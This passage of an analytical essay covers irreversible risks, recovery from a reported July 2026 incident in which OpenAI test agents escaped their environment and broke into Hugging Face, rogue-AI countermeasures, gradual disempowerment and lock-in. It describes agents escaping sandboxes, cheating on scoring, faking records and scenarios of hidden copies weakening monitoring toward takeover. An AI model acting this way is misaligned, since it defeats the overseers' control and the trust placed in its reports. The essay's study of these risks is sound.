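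Mirror bacteria are an unusually easy case for a limit. Any harm they caused would spread as they reproduced, no company or country depends on them, and most of the expected benefits come from molecules that could not reproduce. The people giving something up are also the ones who best understand the danger.

### Does any imaginable harm justify a limit?

If the first premise became a rule that people must never do anything that might cause a permanent loss, it would forbid almost everything. Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 people could still live on Earth, if it can support a billion at a time for another billion years. By that figure, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. A vaccine that would save 9,000 people would be unacceptable if it carried such a chance, and no researcher could prove that it didn't. But Manson's objection to the catastrophe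 principle applies here too, since one of those 9,000 people might have gone on to prevent a much worse epidemic. With probabilities this small, the answer depends entirely on which scenarios people happen to think of.

An essay published by the think tank IEET compares this way of thinking to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation is supposed to make belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists. The essay also denies that people could build a weapon able to kill everyone, or make a technological mistake they could not recover from. The comparison is a good objection to acting on remote possibilities, but the denial is as hard to prove as the fears themselves.

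Bostrom does not defend the extreme rule. In 2002 he wrote that strong versions of the precautionary principle can easily become simplistic. He proposed a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This differs from choosing the option with the best worst case. Extinction is possible whatever people do, so someone who planned only for the worst case would have reason to just enjoy the present.

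People can't ignore every small probability, though. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If their analysis has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does, the real risk is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. It helps to have evidence that doesn't depend on the same calculation. When some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole that swallowed the planet, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's had been striking the Earth for billions of years.

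Defenders of a workable premise should therefore be able to explain how the loss would happen and why nobody could reverse it, and show that the danger is large enough to justify what people would give up under the limit. StarLink maize fails this test because nobody explained how it would cause a permanent catastrophe. Mirror bacteria pass it fairly comfortably, even if the odds of catastrophe are low, because people would give up so little. Advanced AI is a harder case because, although Yudkowsky and Soares explain how control could be lost for good, a limit might also delay cures. In the earlier example, a year's delay led to 6.2 million deaths, so it had to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 1,300 to prevent more deaths among people now alive than it caused.

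The limit could also create a permanent danger. Bostrom has suggested that some future invention might be so destructive that only far-reaching surveillance and a stronger world government could protect people from it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that such a government would probably raise the total risk of existential catastrophe. A government able to stop every dangerous experiment could also stop every attempt to remove it from power, which might produce the locked-in society that Ord lists among existential catastrophes. Scientists who decline to make mirror bacteria don't take this risk, and they can change their minds if new evidence shows that the bacteria would be harmless.

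## Could an AI system that had escaped its operators be brought back under control?

Defenders of limits fear that an advanced AI system might escape and never again let people correct it. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the website for sharing open models. OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack, but people regained control within two weeks of its start.

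### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models ran without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some agents (copies of a model that each work on a task alone) got stuck and looked for ways to cheat. They exploited flaws in the systems around them, reached the internet, exchanged messages and eventually broke into Hugging Face.

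Researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents already had a way to work out the test answers, but they had wrongly inferred that the scoring program would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

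OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed a service inside OpenAI. The security team withdrew the access the agents had gained, rebuilt the service and allowed testing to resume. By 8 July agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people in charge of the repair had not grasped what their colleagues had seen in May, so they fixed the service without knowing that a group of agents had been using it to cooperate.

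Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, when its AI-based monitoring system flagged suspicious signals early in the week of 13 July. Its engineers closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing passwords and keys, and the company told the police. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know whose AI was responsible. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

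On 19 July OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert about agents that were attacking the company's internal network. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July. Attribution therefore took 11 days from the start of the attack, and it came from the company whose models were responsible. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that no law required OpenAI to disclose its role. California's and New York's laws on AI incidents apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

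It is unclear exactly what ended the attack. Hugging Face shut the agents out, but many of their runs had also stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI later ended the remaining tests, then deactivated and encrypted the model that had done most of the damage. The models apparently never left OpenAI's computers and sent their commands from there, so the company could stop all of them by stopping its own tests. Stopping them would have been much harder if they had copied themselves elsewhere.

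The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. They also got into a few accounts at other companies. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets on its site. People could repair most of this by rebuilding machines and changing passwords, but they could not undo the exposure of the private code. The cleanup also has to be thorough, because a later system can use whatever access is left behind. Axios reports that on 19 July, in a separate test, a different OpenAI model found a key left by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator rights.

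### Contained incident or warning?

The incident looks reassuring in some respects. Nobody was hurt, and Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal", which is very different from seeking power for its own sake. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because it let the models reach a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often keep critical systems physically disconnected from the internet. If she is right, OpenAI's mistake was poor engineering of a kind that other engineers already know how to avoid.

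Later experiments partly support this. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A reduction of that size would have cut 700 attackers to about seven. But a single agent set up the main message board that the others joined, so a few attackers might still have been enough to start it.

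OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot". Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, asked Booth what people should expect of much more powerful models if developers cannot contain this one. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents that acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

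Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, makes the strongest claim. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating developers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within about six months agents may be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group could weaken the monitoring meant to find it and draw in newer, more capable models. Staff would meanwhile hand more of their work to those models, until the group controlled how the company built its next ones. By then governments and armies might depend on the models too.

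On this account, people would lose the ability to recover while everything seemed normal and the computers were still in the company's own buildings. An off switch would not help staff who did not know they needed it. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but they tried to mislead the scoring program. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done, all of them small in scale. Cotra fears that a later group of agents might use the same tricks on human investigators, and that people may therefore never get another warning as clear.

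Her "more than halfway" is an impression, because nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is. Her story also requires people to miss something at every step and the agents to stay united. The agents split in July, when some called the attack unethical and left, and some took steps to stop others from transferring private data. A plot among a thousand agents can fail if one of them reports it. Relying on an agent to do so would be unwise, though, because other agents dropped their objections once a fellow agent told them to go ahead.

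Amodei's warning that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is about damage outside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the economic harm in July was minimal, but asks what a more capable swarm with equally bad aims would do. He has in mind a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He was writing in September 2026, so his warning refers to March to September 2027.

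The forecast depends on abilities improving while behaviour and safeguards don't. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* objects that more advanced AI can also come with stronger safeguards and detect malicious activity. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing about this incident, and the next one may look different.

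Even the botnet that Amodei describes might be brought back under control. Defenders largely contained the Conficker worm by blocking the instructions sent to it, even though they could not clean every infected computer. An AI swarm could change its methods far faster than Conficker's makers did, so weeks of negotiation between internet registries would be too slow. But most hijacked home computers could not run a leading AI model, so the swarm would still need data centres. If people found those and shut them down, the botnet would have only the simple programs the swarm had already installed. Those programs could still do a lot of harm, but they could not devise a response to each new defence.

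### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures the US government might try if the system had spread to data centres around the world and nobody could list them. He chose measures that could work worldwide and that one country might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He assumed that the AI threatened imminent catastrophe and could keep running without human maintenance.

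One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each would send out an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below, which can destroy them. A single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would reach three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would also need pauses of unknown length between them, because each one disturbs the atmospheric conditions that the pulse depends on.

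Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse to a tenth, and large data centres may be well shielded. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack might stop AI systems mainly by cutting off their electricity, along with everyone else's. If the AI system had protected machines or stored backups, it might recover sooner than the people fighting it. The launch would also look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear war, and they might fire back unless the US government had already convinced them that it wasn't.

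Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people at once, but it is harder than it sounds, because engineers designed the network to survive the loss of many of its parts. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The government could disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the main servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, once locally stored copies expired. But an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
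- It could make the largest network companies stop directing traffic. Most of these are probably outside the United States, and a capable system might find routes through smaller networks.
- It could physically disconnect cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and the main groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

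Any of these measures might slow the system's spread without removing it from a single computer. People would then have to hunt for the system without the internet, while hospitals, banks and water companies also struggled to work offline.

The remaining option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", simple programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and hunter programs that would find it and delete it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has similarly suggested that people may need to release AI agents that act like white blood cells on the internet. The hunters could have far more computing power, because their makers could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used. But a hunter may need a lot of independence to beat a capable opponent, and more independence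 would make people more likely to lose control of the hunter too.

Vermeer finds the AI tools more promising than the other options, but highly speculative. He concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, so it is very important to prevent such a crisis, and governments should plan and coordinate before one occurs. His reasoning is convincing for the case he studied but applies much less to others, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres and separating networks, as well as attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He expects those to be critical parts of a wider strategy, and he thinks measures like these would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where people know which buildings the system is using. The July models ran in their developer's own facilities, which is about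 as far from his scenario as an escaped system can be.

### Deciding what to do before anyone knows who did it

Even a government with good tools has to know what it is fighting. RAND tested this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). It ran the exercise four times with different players, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, acted as the president's senior security advisers for two hours.

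In the first half of the exercise, an unknown attacker has hit cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attacks. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

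The players' advice in the first half depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to get forces ready around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before it spread. A government can't easily do all three, because sending warships towards China would make it much less likely to share its network data. A wrong guess could waste the days when recovery was easiest, and might also start a war.

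Players in the exercise were given the correct answer after a week. In the real incident, Hugging Face got it after 11 days, from the attacker's owner. Hugging Face had considered both a hosted commercial model and an open-weight one possible. If the owner had been a secretive military laboratory, or if the model had been an open one running on stolen computers, Hugging Face might still not know the answer.

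Players also suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut down particular ones without shutting down everything. They had no communications they could trust if the agents had compromised the telephone network, and no established channel to the Chinese government for this kind of emergency. Many thought that once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second half, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

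That last judgement partly reflects the script, since RAND's designers decided how far the agents had spread before the players could act. The exercise also could not test whether any of the proposed measures would work. It is better evidence about governments than about AI, because it showed that people with relevant experience, given a plausible emergency, mostly asked for information and plans that did not exist.

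### Does computability theory rule out containment?

Some people think mathematics has already settled this question. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no general procedure can determine whether an AI system will cause harm. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

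A perfect harm checker, which would read any program and correctly answer whether running it would hurt someone, cannot exist. For any harmless program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then hurts someone if P stops. The new program would hurt someone exactly when P stops, so the checker could tell us, for every harmless program, whether it stops. Turing proved that this is impossible.

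The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that gives the right answer for *every* program. Some programs are easy to verify as harmless, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. A checker could clear programs like these and answer "don't know" for those it can't settle, and its owner could refuse to run anything it did not clear. The same theorem applies to checking word processors, so it does not by itself show that an AI system is bound to escape.

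Turing's result also concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and time. People can find out whether a program will do a particular thing within its next billion steps, if only by running it for that long on an isolated machine. This is less helpful for AI, because the program may behave differently when it meets the real world. People can also sometimes contain a system without predicting what it will do, as when an engineer cuts the power to a building without knowing what the computers inside were about to do.

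The theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a test that will catch every dangerous AI system. It does not show how likely a given system is to escape, or whether people could recapture one that had. The practical obstacle is that a cautious checker would have to reject almost every modern AI model, because researchers understand too little about how these models work to prove much about their behaviour. Companies would not accept a rule that blocked nearly all their products.

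### What makes recovery likelier

A system with few copies is much easier to remove. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, they have about a 90% chance of finding all the copies when there are 10, but only about a one in 23,000 chance when there are 1,000. This assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently. Investigators might do better if all the copies shared a recognisable trace, or worse if the copies learned from each search. A missed copy matters only if it can run and spread again.

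An escaped AI system is easier to bring back under control if it depends on large data centres, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and have owners whom a government can contact. People can then regain control by finding the places where the system runs, even if they never find every stored copy. This advantage will shrink if chips get cheaper or developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

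Early detection keeps the number of copies low, but only if someone acts on it. In July more than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message. OpenAI began stopping the tests 22 days after the alert on 27 June. Under its new rules, staff who receive the most severe kind of alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work. If one false alarm a month stopped research for a day, the company would lose 12 days a year, which seems reasonable for catching an attack three weeks earlier. With a false alarm every other day, staff would probably start looking for reasons not to pause. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases, which would remove that temptation but also make monitoring errors more serious.

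During the attack, Hugging Face also needed an AI model that would analyse the attacker's commands. Commercial models' safety filters blocked its engineers' requests because the filters could not distinguish investigators from criminals. The engineers instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers, and finished in hours work that they say usually takes days. They now advise other companies to have such a model ready beforehand. This complicates the case for restricting open models, since one helped end the best-known escape so far. But commercial developers could also give defenders access by approving trusted ones in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for doing so after the attack.

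To prepare, governments would need to settle the questions that the players in Robot Insurgency could not answer: who may order a data centre to shut down, how to reach its operators if the telephones fail, and which hospitals and water companies can manage without their computers, and for how long. Much of this would also help against human attackers, so a government could justify paying for it without believing in rogue AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that defences that could reliably stop even a superintelligent AI at the moment it tried to do harm would also protect against a hostile state or a company that used such an AI to seize power, though such defences would be hard to build. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to build resilience and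 keep its leaders' options open, without trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down.

### Vulnerability without an end date

Each of these measures helps people recover from a particular escape, but Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, whose taxonomy separates recoverable losses of control from permanent ones, think the problem would then start again. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have the means to cause a great loss of control, or could get them, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be a system with the wrong goals or a malfunction. They expect society to reach this state unless people deliberately avoid it by limiting where companies use AI and what they let it do. For as long as the state lasted, people would have to maintain testing, monitoring and emergency plans to keep any trigger from leading to disaster.

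The July incident fits this description. OpenAI regained control of its own models, but it expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Recapturing one system doesn't prevent others from escaping, which is partly why companies proposed slowing down after the incident.

How bad such a state would be depends, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, on whether the danger falls over time. If the chance of an irreversible loss were 1% each year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of getting through a century without one. If the yearly chance started at 1% but halved every decade, because defences improved and researchers came to understand the systems better, the chance of never suffering such a loss would be about 82%. Stix and colleagues are right that people would have to keep managing the danger in both cases, but they would have a good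 chance of succeeding only in the second.

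## Can control be lost by degrees, and could a gradual loss be undone?

People could lose control gradually, even if every AI system does exactly what its users ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any rebellion or sudden leap in ability. If an AI system instead broke out of its developer's computers, people would at least know what they had to recapture.

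Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Another is that these systems have never been able to run without people. Factories need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and religions need believers to pass them on. The researchers think people underrate this second reason because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people. If AI did the work instead, businesses and governments would have less reason to look after people, and people would have fewer ways to make them do it.

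### Economies, states and cultures

For over a century, about 60% of US national output has gone to pay workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people earn money by working, and most businesses earn it by selling to them. If AI systems become better and cheaper at nearly every job, a company that still waits for human approval will lose business to faster rivals. Students and employers will also stop investing in skills that AI may soon make worthless, which will make people easier to replace.

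People could still grow richer in such an economy if they owned shares or received government payments. If their wealth grew by 3% a year while the economy grew by 10%, after 30 years they would be 2.4 times richer, but their share of the economy would be 14% of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people live well but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. If the price of land rose as fast as the economy, the same people could buy only 14% as much land as before, even though they could afford more of almost everything else.

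Governments depend on people for taxes, obedience and staff. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped push rulers into sharing power. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. AI profits could put many more governments in that position. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, and it could draft laws too complex for a citizen to follow. Norway has remained democratic despite earning a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its people's work and taxes.

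Culture is the most speculative of the three cases. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues cite the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This shows that AI systems can pass on a pattern, but because people did the posting, it does not yet show that AI systems could keep a culture going without them.

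Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy government might not be able to correct an economy that had stopped serving people, because influence between the three spheres can run in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway both governments and public attitudes. A remedy in one sphere can also put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but people who used to fund the government now depend on it for their living.

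### Where a reversal would fail

People could gradually lose skills, bargaining power and legal authority, and different factors would determine how hard each is to regain.

Skills are probably the easiest to recover. A country that had stopped training accountants could start again with textbooks, retired accountants or AI tutors. Training would take a few years, or longer for surgeons, but the country could do it if its government and people wanted to.

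Bargaining power comes from being needed, so nobody can restore it just by passing a law. Suppose a government collects 100 a month in revenue, and its citizens strike for a month to demand a reform that would cost it 10. If their work brings in 60 of the 100, the government does better to give in. If AI systems take over the work until people bring in only 9, the government does better to sit out the strike. People would lose the ability to force the reform in the year the figure fell from 11 to 9, even though that year would look much like the years before and after it. A law that reserved jobs for people would restore their wages but not much of their leverage, because the government could repeal it and lose little.

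Legal authority can formally survive much longer than people's skills and bargaining power. Voters might still elect a parliament whose members relied on AI systems to advise them and to write and carry out laws. As long as officials and machines obeyed it, the parliament could use its authority to rebuild skills or limit what AI systems may own. A reversal is therefore most likely to succeed after people have started losing skills and bargaining power but before their legal authority has become a formality. By then, voters might no longer want a reversal. Chin and colleagues define control as setting and achieving goals, and they count being unable to change goals as one way of losing it.

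Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could reach a point from which they cannot recover. They base this forecast on incentives, and no society has yet tested it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for a fifth of the work, people would keep some leverage. Kulveit and colleagues think governments can still act. They suggest measuring how much of the economy AI accounts for and how many major corporate decisions it makes, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

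### How a regime could make itself permanent

Nobody has to intend gradual disempowerment. A ruler might also set out to stop all further change, and in *AGI and Lock-in* Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any mental work that people can, could make this possible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

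1. One country, company or alliance comes to dominate the world and writes a constitution it wants to keep.
2. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
3. It puts that AGI in charge of the machines that do police and military work, with orders to stop anyone from building machines that are not loyal to the constitution.
4. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
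5. When later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

Copying makes accidental loss extremely unlikely, but only if the copies fail independently. Suppose the regime keeps ten copies, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01^10, and the chance of this happening within a billion years is about one in 100 billion. But a flaw in the original would be in all ten copies, and reloading the original would not reveal it. The second step is also a large assumption, since developers do not yet know how to give an AI system a goal reliably.

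MacAskill adds other ways today's values could last. Dictators eventually die, but one who could copy his mind into a computer might rule indefinitely and staff the army with copies of himself. Rulers who could design the next generation of citizens, human or digital, might not need surveillance, because those citizens would sincerely support them. People who could edit their own minds might make themselves permanently certain of a religion or loyal to a party.

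MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". It covers events that could easily have gone another way, and whose effects last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime and predictably make the future better or worse. "Lock-in" suggests that nobody can change course, but a dictator who lives for ever could do so at any time and simply never does. The distinction makes little difference to the dictator's subjects, who cannot escape in either case. MacAskill's best guess is that events this century will reduce the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) by about a third, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. He says he is not confident that these events will happen.

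### Would owners, rivals or time undo it?

Legal rights may not be enough to protect people, though many would expect them to be. Shareholders would own the AI companies, voters would outnumber shareholders, and both could order a change of course. Pensioners can keep their income and political influence after they stop working, but they live among workers who expect to be old one day and who could strike or vote in their defence. If nobody's work were needed, everyone would be in the pensioners' position without those allies. Owning the companies may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Most aristocrats remained comfortable, so the example is a better warning about lost influence than about poverty.

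Competition between societies may protect against a permanent regime, but it could end. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) acknowledges that such competition could keep things changing, which he counts as a weak point in his own case that this century could settle the long-run future. MacAskill answers that competition could end if one power won, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no country could threaten another. Countries might also sign treaties that AGI systems would enforce indefinitely.

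The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, a single immortal power could forbid change; in the other, competition could go on until the fittest values were the most common. To regain control from a single power, people would need to overthrow or persuade it. Under competition, no ruler would be safe, but that would not help people regain control if AI-run companies and armies kept beating human-run ones. Competition drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

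Past regimes that looked permanent also fell. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, and Spaniards voted in free elections less than two years after his death. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the Soviet Union was gone by the end of the year. MacAskill argues that technology could remove the causes that brought these regimes down, since an AI ruler might not age and robot soldiers might not refuse orders. A regime that still depended on mortal leaders and human soldiers would probably be as fragile as earlier ones. MacAskill also compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. This is a weaker argument, because the comparison doesn't show that history will come to rest too.

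### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In the autumn of 2026, people who run AI companies began to argue in public about whether humanity should give up power on purpose. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said at Harvard in October that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would displace people as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people shared this view because they thought it inevitable, not because they thought it good. In the published lecture, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he imagines a company that can do almost everything without human labour, and does it better than human competitors who use AI. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to stop controlling it themselves.

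Some insiders see handing control to AI as the least bad outcome. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not want a benevolent AI to rule people but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. The employee thought AI rule would be much better than everyone dying.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions who said some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers after the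 cars have proved safer. The article also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Without naming Anthropic, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that he wanted people to have agency over the future and that offering them a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control would be "a terrible sales pitch", also without naming Anthropic.

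Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, because people should not trade self-determination for efficiency. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that he distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where more independent AI could save many lives. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

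All three men therefore reject government by AI, at least in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects instead that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such a technology at all.

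Amodei's distinction is clear for a self-driving car, but the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* shows how it could fail. A finance minister might sign a budget that one AI system drafted, using another's forecasts, after a third had checked the sums. Each system has only done a task, but the minister may be unable to judge the budget or write a different one. Anthropic already faces a version of this problem. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude, the company's model, to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September.

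OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any company has a stable way to build superintelligence and keep people in charge. He discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to use AI monitors to keep people in charge, and notes that Barak expects people to lose control on the present path.

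### Could people take the power back?

People who voluntarily transfer control of a single service, and keep the right to reverse the transfer, could probably take it back as long as enough of them can still do the work. Suppose a government gives air traffic control to an AI system and keeps the legal right to take it back. It has 1,000 human controllers, 5% of them leave each year, and nobody trains replacements. If it needs at least 400 to run a reduced service, it could take control back for about 17 years. After that, it would still have the legal right but too few controllers to use it. The government could prevent this by paying 400 controllers to keep practising and having them run the airspace for a few days each year. It would also have to stop traffic from growing beyond what they could handle, which would mean giving up some of the benefit of using AI.

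A right to take back government as a whole would be much weaker. Citizens would need to notice that something was wrong, although AI systems might write most of the reports they relied on. They would then need to agree on a recall and enforce it. If AI systems also ran the police and the army, the recall would succeed only if those systems complied. Even if they did, a country that went back to slower human decisions might fall behind its rivals, so its leaders could keep the right for decades without daring to use it.

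Some arrangements would make a right of recall last longer. A transfer of power to an AGI could expire every few years unless voters renewed it, so that doing nothing would return power to people. Human officials could count the votes and keep physical control of the data centres and weapons. An AGI could also enforce the right of recall, using the methods that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe for enforcing a constitution. But people would then be relying on the AGI to give up power when asked, and if its makers had got its goals wrong, people might discover this only when they tried to take power back.

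## Could a limit be drawn in the right place and enforced?

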